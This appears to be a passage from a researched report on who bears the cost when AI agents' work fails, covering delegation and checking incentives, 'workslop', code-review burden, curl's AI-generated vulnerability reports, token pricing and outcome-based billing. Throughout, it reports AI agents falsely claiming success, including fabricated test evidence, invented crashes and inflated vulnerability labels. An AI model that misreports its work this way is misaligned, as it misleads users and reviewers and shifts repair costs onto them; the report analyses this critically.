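Suppose two faster workers each need 1.25 units to do a task by hand, and their checking skills are 0.24 and 0.26. The first would get 3.23 from delegating with a check and 3.25 from working by hand, so does everything by hand. The second would get 3.27 from delegating, so delegates everything and puts a little over half of the possible effort into checking. The second worker gains 0.02 by delegating, but the employer gets 6.26 instead of 7.13. The employer gets less from the better checker because this worker checks well enough to benefit from delegating, but not well enough to make it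 safe.

Whether poor checkers do a task by hand or delegate it without checking depends on how fast they work. Unchecked delegation lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss to the worker equal to 1.4 units of effort. A poor checker who needs 1.5 units to do the task by hand will therefore delegate everything, while one who needs 1.3 will delegate nothing.

The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual in the main example. The worker who needs 2.5 units starts checking when their skill passes about 0.18, and their checking effort rises from zero. That effort jumps if a brief check is nearly useless, as when someone has to set up a whole system before testing anything. Huang and colleagues found such jumps when they changed the model so that the first bit of checking caught very little or took a lot of effort.

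### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues model AI errors but not false reports, since the AI never describes its own work. The worker knows that the AI succeeds 65% of the time. One way to add overclaiming is to let it mislead the worker about the AI's reliability, and Huang and colleagues do examine a worker who believes the success rate is 70%.

That mistake can hurt both the worker and the employer. Consider a worker who needs one unit of effort to do a task by hand and has a checking skill of only 0.05. With accurate beliefs, this worker would do the task by hand, which is worth 3.5 to the worker and 7.2 to the employer. If the worker believes, because of false reports, that the AI is right 70% of the time, they delegate without checking. The actual values then fall to 3.1 for the worker and 4.9 for the employer.

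The model also leaves out the colleague who receives the work. It can count that colleague's time only as part of the employer's loss from failure, so it can't represent how the burden moves between employees. It covers one task and omits reputation and any change in the worker's skill at checking. Huang and colleagues fitted it to one radiologist's results on 38 cases to illustrate how to use data with the model, not to test whether people behave as it describes.

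### Work passed to colleagues

Workday's rework figures mainly cover people fixing output from AI they used themselves. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked about AI output that people receive from colleagues. They call it "workslop" when it looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking.

In a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that respondents spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. According to Fortune (2025), 18% of the workslop came from people who reported to the recipient and 16% from managers or others above the recipient. Colleagues at the same level were the largest group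 of senders, and they usually have no authority to make one another redo the work.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive it, which averages about $74 a month across all employees.

In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) criticizes the survey for not comparing AI work with what people would have received without AI. Colleagues sent one another bad work long before chatbots existed, so someone who sends careless AI output might have sent something equally careless, or worse, without it. Collins also objects that the researchers asked about unhelpful AI work but not helpful AI work, so the survey can't show whether AI saves or wastes time overall.

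Respondents had to estimate how much of the work they received was content they believed to be AI-generated that looked complete but was unhelpful, low in quality or lacking in effort. They could have wrongly blamed AI for poor work that a colleague did without it. BetterUp presents the two hours as the time spent per incident, but Collins, who read the questionnaire, says respondents reported the time they had spent over the past month. BetterUp also sells coaching as a remedy, which is another reason for caution.

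Later surveys found similar rates. BetterUp reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop, based on surveys that ran until March 2026 and covered nearly 2,300 people in three countries. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a US figure of 38%, with recipients spending 3.4 hours a month on workslop. These surveys support the claim that AI users pass work on to colleagues, but they don't measure overclaiming, because a long, vague slide deck is workslop even if nobody said anything false about it.

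One of the researchers told RNZ's *What is workslop?* that 53% of people who received workslop admitted to producing it themselves. A worker can therefore save time on their own tasks but lose it on their colleagues' work.

### Code reviewers

Code review makes the transfer easy to see, because someone has to judge a change good enough before a project can accept it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most of the respondents' objections weren't to AI itself, and they were willing to review a request if it was limited in scope, explained why the project needed the change, included evidence beyond passing automated tests, and came from someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

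When a contributor leaves out information the reviewer needs, the reviewer has to supply it. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt". For example, a contributor who writes "tested" without explaining how leaves the reviewer to work out what the tests covered, even if the claim is true. The survey recorded what people said they do, not how long it takes them. Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

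Often nobody does the checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. People left a recorded review on 5,350 of them, or about 16%. Other agents were the only reviewers of another 7,625. Some maintainers will have read a request without commenting, so the share that a person looked at is higher. But if no one checked a request, the risk of undetected errors falls on whoever uses the software.

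### curl and its volunteers

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. It used to pay a "bug bounty" to outsiders who found security flaws. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, shows what went wrong in a set of slides. One AI-written report described a faulty function, a session in a debugging tool and the crash that followed. The function did not exist and the crash did not happen, as Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, explains. The sender had claimed a test that nobody had run, and the maintainers had to establish that for themselves.

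According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, because junk reports had become so frequent. It also left HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, but returned in March. By then the reports were much better. Ending the payments may have helped, since a false report no longer offered the sender a chance of easy money. The tools people used may also have improved the reports. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl's experience isn't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

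The project's work has not decreased as security reports have improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but there are far more accurate ones. Before the middle of the year, the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg explains that each one involves verifying the claim, judging how serious it is, writing a fix, finding out when the bug first appeared, writing a public advisory and discussing it all with the person who sent the report. In October, about ten reports arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

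Some reports still exaggerate. A scan by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one. In November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had chosen to join, sent 45 findings that it labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
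| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these would have had the team replace correct code with code containing the flaw it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to a real problem, and Stenberg considers the reports high-quality apart from the label. Most of the extra work at curl now comes from the number of reports and exaggerated severity, not invented tests. More honest agents would reduce the burden on maintainers but wouldn't remove it as long as a report takes minutes to generate and hours to assess.

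curl has responded by changing its rules. Since October 26, people have had to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so curl's users now bear part of the cost as well. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests. Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand the change their agent made. Under the cap, they have to get those changes into shape before they can send more.

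The curl maintainers still approve every contribution themselves. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* welcomes the record number of new contributors that AI has brought curl in 2026, but reviewing their work takes more of his time. In the same week, Anthropic's service sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release.

### Can employers correct this?

An employer has more control than a volunteer project because it can change pay, assign reviewers and discipline people. In the model, paying for good results is an expensive way to get more checking. The worker in the first example would start checking only if the reward for success rose from 8 to about 16.4. The employer would pay the extra 8.4 on the 65% of tasks that succeed, or about 5.4 per task, which exceeds the 4.9 each task is worth to it. If the worker's checking skill were 0.15 instead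 of 0.1, a rise from 8 to about 10 would be enough, so a bonus that gets one worker to check can be wasted on another.

Penalties affect the worker's choice in the same way as rewards, because the choice depends on the gap between success and failure. Raising the worker's loss from 6 to about 14.4 would also get them to check, without the employer paying a bonus. But the job would then be worth about 0.2 to the worker instead of 3.1, and many people would leave.

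Paying for the checking itself is cheaper. A payment of about 0.61 for a full check would persuade the same worker to do one, and the employer would be 0.18 better off. This works only if the employer can tell whether the worker did the check or just claimed to. An employer that can watch the work that closely could do even better by telling this worker to do the task by hand.

A better agent might not help either. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker who needs one unit of effort and has a checking skill of 0.05 stops working by hand and delegates without checking. The worker gains 0.3, but the employer loses 1.0.

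Assigning a reviewer makes checking somebody's job, but it doesn't give the sender a reason to check first. The sender may even check less, knowing that someone else will look. Reviewers also run out of time, as suggested by the falling share of human reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Employers can hand the reviewing to AI, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45.20% of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. Many of the AI reviewers' comments gave developers nothing useful to act on. The gap doesn't show that AI review caused the lower merge rate, though, because maintainers may have saved their own attention for the more promising requests. In an online experiment, Almog, Lippman and Martin (*When an AI Judges Your Work*,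 2026) found that people who knew AI would judge their work produced more of it, but at lower quality for a given quantity. The participants weren't supervising agents, but the result suggests that senders may take less care if they expect no person to read what they send.

The remaining option is to make the sender responsible for the work, whoever or whatever produced it. Many workers already expect this. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, and 187 of them made a point that the researchers summarize as "Your saving is the reader's bill". Open-source projects have begun to add this responsibility to their rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

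Disclosure is the weaker of the two requirements because the reviewer learns that AI was involved but not whether anyone checked the result. It also penalises honest people. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which workers who disclosed their use of AI lost some of their colleagues' trust and seemed less competent, which gives others a reason not to disclose theirs.

Making senders answerable for their work gives them more reason to check it only if bad work comes back to them. Suppose a sender could prevent faults in a document by checking it for 20 minutes, and a faulty document takes up 116 minutes of the recipient's time, the figure reported in the workslop survey. Checking every document would then save the firm time if more than about 17% would otherwise be faulty. But if recipients quietly fix the faults, the sender still saves 20 minutes by not checking. If they return the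 document, the sender has to repair it and may decide that checking is quicker. Recipients who produce workslop themselves may be reluctant to complain, so managers may have to make it normal to return bad work.

Strict rules can also discourage people who did nothing wrong. Afroz and colleagues, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, studied 294 open-source projects under pressure from AI contributions and estimated that one-time contributors were 18.18% less likely to get a change merged than they would otherwise have been. Newcomers find it hardest to show that they really tested their work because they have no track record. Rules about returning bad work also don't help when the recipient can't see the fault.

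## Who pays for the computation spent on unfinished work?

When an agent reports that a task is done and the user finds that it isn't, the agent often has to run again. The seller's pricing determines who pays for both runs.

Under metered pricing, the buyer pays for what the agent uses, usually at a fixed price per token, whatever the result. The buyer therefore pays for both the failed run and any repeat.

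Under credit-based pricing, the buyer purchases credits in advance and the vendor deducts some for each piece of work. If the deductions follow token use, credits are a prepaid form of metering. If the vendor deducts a fixed number per request, it bears the extra cost of an unusually long run, but the buyer still spends more credits to repeat a request that was left unfinished.

A flat subscription allows use up to a limit for a monthly fee. Until the user reaches the limit, the vendor bears the cost of repeating the work. After that, the user has to wait for the allowance to reset or pay for more.

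In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build new software from a client's incomplete requirements, the agent's computation cost an average of $5.39 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $11.03 with Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows who would pay to repeat a task once at the GPT-6 Astra price.

| Pricing | User's extra cost | Vendor's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Metered | $5.39 | None |
| Credits, deducted by use | Credits worth $5.39 | None |
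| Credits, fixed deduction per request | The same deduction again | Any computation the deduction doesn't cover |
| Subscription, below the limit | None | Up to $5.39 |
| Subscription, at the limit | $5.39 for extra use, or a wait | None |

Under a subscription, the vendor's cost for repeated work depends on whether it runs its own model. A vendor that buys tokens from a model provider pays for the repeated work, so the provider still earns money from it. A vendor that runs its own model pays only for hardware and electricity. Either vendor may eventually recover the cost from all its subscribers through higher fees or lower usage limits.

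Subscriptions also make the cost of a failed run hard to see. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report that they used 1.66 billion input tokens in eight days to build their experiment and analyse its results. They gave no dollar figure for that work because they had a subscription.

### How much computation do failed runs use?

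Alier Forment and colleagues measured the cost of one fixed task using seven agent programs and five models. The agents had to find an issue in a private repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository instead of trusting the agents' reports.

The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510, though the paper elsewhere gives these figures as 170,937 and 83,600. Failed runs used about twice as many tokens by either set of figures, but only six of the 46 runs failed, so the true ratio could be quite different.

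The share of money wasted is even less certain. Some agents reached the repository through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside tools, and others used command-line programs. Three of 19 runs failed in each group, but failed runs took up 12.9% of estimated spending in the MCP group and 2.2% in the command-line group. The MCP failures happened to involve more expensive combinations of model and software.

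The MCP figure was originally above 40%. The team then discovered that its own configuration error had caused one expensive run to fail. The cost looked ordinary and the records showed no error, but the agent named the faulty setting in its closing message. Because the agent reported the problem accurately, the researchers did not blame the wrong cause.

In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs lasted 4.07 times as long as successful runs but cost only 1.27 times as much. A buyer who paid by the minute would therefore lose far more on such a failure than one who paid by the token.

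*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined when runs go wrong, using 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these attempts, 1,184 failed. Human reviewers marked the error that decided each failure and the point after which the agent never recovered. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, but the median failed run lasted 27 steps.

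Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon afterwards. The table shows what agents mostly did after that point.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
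| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where the agent spent more steps on something else. Fabricated success is a narrower category than overclaiming, because an agent can falsely report success without inventing evidence. It was also among the failures that used less computation, because the agent stops soon after announcing success. The larger cost comes later, when somebody believes the report or has to run the task again.

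Vendors can't easily save this money by stopping doomed runs early. The reviewers identified the point of no return in hindsight, but when Zhao and colleagues asked another model to monitor runs using only the steps so far, it caught at most 28.8% of cases that had passed that point.

### What counts as a wasted token?

Successful runs contain waste too. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts output as waste if removing it would lose no useful work. By that definition, about 18% of the output tokens in the sample were waste. The sample covered six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, across customer service, coding and general tool use.

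A language model read each transcript and marked four kinds of waste:

- restating information the agent already had
- fetching the same information twice
- padding, such as announcing an action immediately before taking it
- detours, which seemed reasonable at the time but proved unnecessary

Detours made up most of the waste for almost every model. They are the hardest kind to avoid, because an agent can't always predict which approach will work.

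The team tested the definition by deleting restatements and padding from the reasoning of one model, Kimi K3, as it worked. Deleting 41% of its reasoning on coding tasks barely changed its success rate, which was 89.0% without deletions and 89.5% with them. On general tool-use tasks, deleting 46% lowered the rate from 65.0% to 62.3%. The model therefore didn't need most of the deleted text.

The 18% is a share of output, not of the bill. Agents reread earlier material at every step, so input usually makes up most of the cost. In the repository experiment, output accounted for between 2.6% and 25% of the estimated cost of a completed run, depending on the agent program. Wasted output would therefore directly account for about 0.5% to 4.5% of the bill. The full effect would be larger, because wasted output becomes input for later steps.

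The 18% does not measure false reports either, since an agent could take only useful steps and still falsely report that it had finished. It also misses long, futile runs. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents produced much more output as they retried installations that could not work, but the measured share of waste fell because each retry looked reasonable.

The agent software caused some of the waste. OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and retries. Under metered pricing, the user pays for the tokens such a mistake consumes.

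### Cost per completed task

A buyer comparing agents needs a price that includes their failures:

cost per completed task = total spending ÷ tasks truly completed

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent cost $0.52 per attempt and solved 76.67% of its tasks, or about $0.68 per solved task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) calculates tokens per solved task and includes those used in failed runs, because whoever deploys the agent pays for them.

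The calculation goes wrong if the buyer takes the number of completed tasks from the agent's reports. The two agents discussed earlier each complete 80 of 100 tasks, but one reports 80% of its failures as done and the other reports 10%. Suppose each run costs $5.

| Per 100 tasks | Agent that often overclaims | More honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $500 | $500 |
| Tasks reported as done | 96 | 82 |
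| Tasks truly completed | 80 | 80 |
| Cost per task reported as done | $5.21 | $6.10 |
| Cost per completed task | $6.25 | $6.25 |

The agents cost the same, but the one that overclaims looks 15% cheaper. A buyer who trusted the reports would choose it and underestimate the cost of a completed task by a sixth.

Retries raise the cost further. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used recorded runs of a GPT-5 coding agent on 500 tasks to calculate the effect of restarting failed tasks from scratch. Allowing up to four attempts per task instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32.

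The last completions cost more than the average. Each extra completion cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. The cost rose because the agent tended to complete the easier tasks first, which left mostly harder ones for later attempts. The agent itself had not become worse or more expensive to run.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance of completing each of 50 hard ones. After one attempt at each, it will have completed an average of 45 easy tasks and five hard ones. Of the 50 tasks left, 45 are hard, so retrying all 50 adds only nine completions on average and uses half as much computation as the first round.

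Huang assumes that something checks each attempt before the next one starts. Without that check, false reports of success would prevent many retries. If this agent had reported 80% of its first-attempt failures as done, a system that trusted it would have retried only about eight tasks in 100 and recorded another 32 as complete. The system's spending would look low because it had left those 32 tasks unfinished.

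### Do sellers profit from failure?

Under metered pricing, a seller that makes a profit on each token earns more when its agent has to run again. This weakens its incentive to prevent failures, particularly if buyers can't tell how many runs were necessary.

A seller that charges by usage can also profit from unnecessary effort. When Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi K3's reasoning effort from "high" to "max", its success rate did not measurably improve, but tasks it solved at both settings cost 1.62 times as much at "max". A seller that recommended "max" for such work would be charging customers for computation they didn't need.

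Under a flat subscription, the vendor saves money when runs are short, so it has less reason to have an agent run a final round of tests before reporting. Those tests might prevent a false "done", but the vendor would pay for them while the user received much of the benefit.

Sellers could also overstate the token count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the seller bills for four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The user receives the same word either way and can't see which tokens the model produced.

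Requiring providers to disclose each token's probability would make implausible splits easier to spot, but would not remove the incentive. The team wrote a program that searches for longer splits that still seem plausible. With one small Llama model, it could inflate billed tokens by up to 11.2% under the loosest setting tested, but only 0.28% under the strictest. These tests used unusually high randomness, which people might choose for creative writing, so the risk could be smaller for coding agents.

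Artola Velasco and colleagues recommend charging by the character, so that the bill doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. They acknowledge that a provider could still earn more by making its model wordier. The buyer would also still pay for failed runs.

One objection is that sellers have too much to lose. Misreporting tokens would break their terms of service, and customers might leave if they discovered it or if agents needed too many repeats. If a seller's profit margin stays the same, a 20% increase in the average bill raises its profit only if fewer than one customer in six leaves. Buyers also have alternatives. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-6 Astra cost about half as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1 and scored higher.

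Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have cheated despite similar risks, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data. Smaller AI providers may also have less reputation to lose. Competition could worsen overreporting if buyers compare only the advertised price per token. A dishonest provider could charge 20% less per token, report 25% more tokens and earn the same from each answer while attracting more customers.

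That trick works less well on buyers who compare the cost per completed task, because the extra tokens raise that cost. Outside auditors could also help. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) developed a test that caught simulated misreporting within about 70 outputs while keeping the chance of falsely accusing an honest provider below 5%. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which providers of proprietary models may not want to share.

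The researchers showed that overcharging is possible and could be profitable by writing misreporting programs themselves and running them on publicly available models. They did not find a provider doing it. Similarly, if a seller earns money from retries, that does not prove it makes its agents fail.

### Refunds for failed runs

A refund could shift the cost of a failed run to the vendor, but someone first has to establish that the run failed. A vendor can detect a crash from its own records and refund it automatically. But a run that ends normally with a false "done" looks like a success, so the user would usually have to notice the problem and request a refund.

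Claiming a refund for a single run is rarely worth the effort. If the user's time costs $100 an hour, a $5.39 refund covers just over three minutes of that time. A large customer can spread the effort over many runs or negotiate service credits.

The vendor may also dispute a refund claim. It is clearly at fault if its software starts the agent in the wrong environment, but a run can also fail because the user's instructions were unclear. A vendor that refunded every run a user disliked would refund some completed work. This moral hazard on the buyer's side gives the vendor a reason to demand evidence that costs more to gather than the refund is worth.

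### Computation is usually cheaper than labour

Computation made up about 11% of the middle estimate of the cost of dealing with a false report. At the prices in *SWE-Clar*, the computation for an entire task costs about as much as three to seven minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

An agent that is cheap to run can be expensive to use if people have to repair its failures. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, the cheapest agent cost $0.10 per attempt and the most accurate cost $0.52. The cheapest agent also cost much less per solved task, but it failed 34.33% of its tasks, compared with 23.33% for the most accurate. If a person had to repair every failure at $60 each, the average cost per task would be $20.70 with the cheapest agent and $14.52 with the most accurate.

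Labour costs also change the value of a retry. In Huang's data, an extra completion on the second attempt cost about $3 in computation, which is cheap if automated tests can confirm it. However, only about 16% of second attempts succeeded. If every second attempt ended in a "done" report that a person had to check for $30, the checks would cost about $189 per extra completion, more than the $60 it would cost to have someone repair the work.

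Computation is a larger share of the cost when people are less involved. A firm that runs hundreds of agents overnight and checks their work automatically may spend far more on tokens than on supervision, so repeated runs could be a large part of its costs.

### Falling prices

The price of computation is falling quickly, though estimates of the speed differ. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

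That estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The cost also falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted list prices across the market for the models' abilities. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. The data did not establish that the adjusted price of a completed task fell. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they can't show that Epoch AI's estimate is wrong.

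Computation that costs $5.39 per task now would cost about $0.41 after a year at Epoch AI's rate of price decline and $3.23 at Zhu's. But even the faster decline would lower the middle estimate for dealing with a false report only from $40.08 to $36.08, because nearly all the rest is labour.

Buyers who always want the newest model may save much less. Zhu found that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so these buyers get a more capable agent for similar money. When costs fall, a metered buyer pays less for each repeat as soon as the seller cuts its token price, but under a subscription the vendor keeps the saving until it lowers the fee or raises the usage limit.

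## Does paying only for results shift the cost to the seller?

Under outcome-based pricing, a vendor charges only when its agent achieves a defined result, such as resolving a customer's support request. The vendor pays for the computing used in attempts that don't count, so it bears part of the cost of a visible failure. But a false report of success can count as a result, and the buyer then pays the fee and still has the unfinished work.

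### What vendors count as a result

The clearest published examples are customer-service agents. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules for Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom. Zendesk, a competitor, introduced its current rules in May 2026. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives a Salesforce executive's definition for that company's Help Agent.

| Agent | Price per result | What counts | Who decides | If the customer returns |
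|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom Fin | $0.99 for a resolved conversation | The customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more help | Intercom, from the customer's replies or silence | Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| Zendesk AI agents | $1.50 or $2.00, according to a competitor | 72 hours without a follow-up, then a favourable verdict on the conversation | A language model run by Zendesk | A follow-up within 72 hours delays or prevents the charge |
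| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | At least two turns of messages and no negative final feedback, and the customer doesn't ask for a person or ends with positive feedback | Salesforce, by fixed rules | The rules consider only the original conversation |

The Zendesk prices come from *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained* by My AskAI, a Zendesk competitor, which lists the lower price for customers who commit to a plan. Aissist, another competitor, reports that Zendesk doesn't publish a rate, so a buyer should ask for a quote.

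HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation and $1.00 for each sales lead its agent recommends, according to Claw Times. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* reports that Sierra, an Intercom competitor, also charges per resolution.

These prices can save buyers money on failures that the vendor recognises. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists a charge of $2 per conversation, whatever the result. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, 100 conversations would cost $200 under the older charge and $140 under the new one. HubSpot previously charged $1.00 for every conversation. At its reported 65% resolution rate, the bill for 100 conversations falls from $100 to $32.50.

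The vendor also chooses which results to charge for, and can add new ones. Intercom used to charge only for resolutions. It now also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff to a person. Intercom argues that the handoff is valuable if the buyer wanted it. That is reasonable, but a paid "outcome" no longer has to mean that the agent solved the customer's problem. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

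### When silence counts as success

Intercom calls it an "assumed resolution" when a customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help. When a company uses Fin, Intercom's AI agent, with another vendor's help desk, 24 hours without a reply from the customer counts as an assumed resolution. Salesforce waits two hours in a text conversation and ten minutes on a voice call.

A customer who stops replying may have got a working answer or may have given up. Intercom confirms that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the Salesforce executive told Martin, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next." If a vendor bills such a conversation as resolved, its records don't support that claim.

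Intercom promises not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for a person. But if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before the transfer, and the customer stops replying without supplying it, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Vendors have a practical reason to count a customer's silence as a resolution, because many satisfied customers never say that their problem was solved. If only one in five satisfied customers confirmed, a vendor would have to charge $4.95 per confirmed resolution to earn as much from them as it does by charging $0.99 and counting silence.

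Confirmation wouldn't catch every false report. If the customer in Banerjee's refund example thanked the agent before leaving, Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce would probably all charge even though the refund never happened. Intercom would count a confirmed resolution. Zendesk's language model evaluates the text and not the payment system, so the conversation would appear to have ended well. Salesforce would find no negative feedback.

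If the agent had admitted that it couldn't process the refund and the customer had asked for a person, none of the three would normally have charged for a resolution. The false claim therefore lets the vendor charge for a failed conversation. Under metered pricing, the vendor would earn roughly the same either way. Outcome-based pricing can thus give a vendor a stronger reason to tolerate overclaiming, though that doesn't show that any vendor does.

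In Advani's simulated customer-service conversations, a vendor that charged for false successes as well as real ones would have collected 7% of its fees from the false ones. This is a rough guide to the amount at stake, since real customers would catch some false successes and newer models may produce fewer.

In 2024, a customer complained about this kind of charge in Zendesk's community thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, writing that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. The customer's plan included 210 a month. Under Zendesk's 2026 rules, conversations that fail the language model's check no longer count against the customer's allowance. That should remove some false resolutions, but Zendesk still uses its own model to determine which ones.

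Disputes have the same limit. Salesforce offers to supply transcripts and a report so that a buyer can check that it applied its rules correctly. Those rules don't require the customer's problem to be solved, so a buyer could lose the dispute even if it wasn't. With Intercom, the buyer has a better chance if the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer starts a new one or telephones instead, the rule as written leaves the first charge in place.

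### What a refunded fee covers

Suppose a vendor charges $20 per completed task for the overclaiming agent in the earlier cost example. Out of 100 tasks, the agent completes 80 but reports 96 as done. If the vendor bills for every task the agent reports as done, the user pays $1,920. The 80 completed tasks should have cost $1,600, so the overcharge is $320.

This agent costs its user $2,704 more per 100 tasks in checks, repairs and undetected losses than an equally capable agent that admits most of its failures. Refunding the whole $320 would cover about 12% of that.

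The user probably wouldn't recover the whole $320 either. Checking all 96 reports costs $2,880 and catches an average of 14.4 of the 16 false ones, which would bring $288 in refunds. The checks are still worthwhile because they prevent larger losses, but the refunds alone wouldn't justify them, since they average only $3 per $30 check.

To cover the $2,704, the vendor would have to pay the user about $188 for each false report the user caught, more than nine times the fee. Customer service has a similar gap. Sacra estimates that it costs roughly $10 to $15 for a person to resolve a request. If a customer returns after a false resolution and a person has to help, the $0.99 refund covers at most a tenth of that cost.

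Refunds also do little to discourage overclaiming. The vendor earns nothing when its agent admits a failure or when the user catches a false report, but it earns $20 when a false report goes unnoticed. Unless the contract adds a penalty or customers leave, the vendor can only gain from overclaiming.

A user who wants to save money by checking fewer reports needs a contract with a much larger penalty for false ones. If the user checks every report and catches 90% of the false ones, a penalty of $2.22 for each one caught cancels the vendor's average gain from them. If the user checks one report in ten at random, the penalty has to be about $202, because 91% of false reports then earn the fee.

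### Who gains in a simulated firm?

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates how payment rules divide the gains from AI between a model provider, a firm and an employee who supervises an agent. Language models played the employees, with some prompted to maximise the tokens used ("token-max") and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost ("outcome-max"). Tests hidden from the employees determined whether the work was correct.

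On a set of real software problems, token-max and outcome-max succeeded about equally often (48.8% and 48.2%), but outcome-max used less than half as many tokens. It solved fewer of the hardest problems (25.0% compared with 39.8%). Some outcome-max employees accepted a faulty fix that further questions might have exposed.

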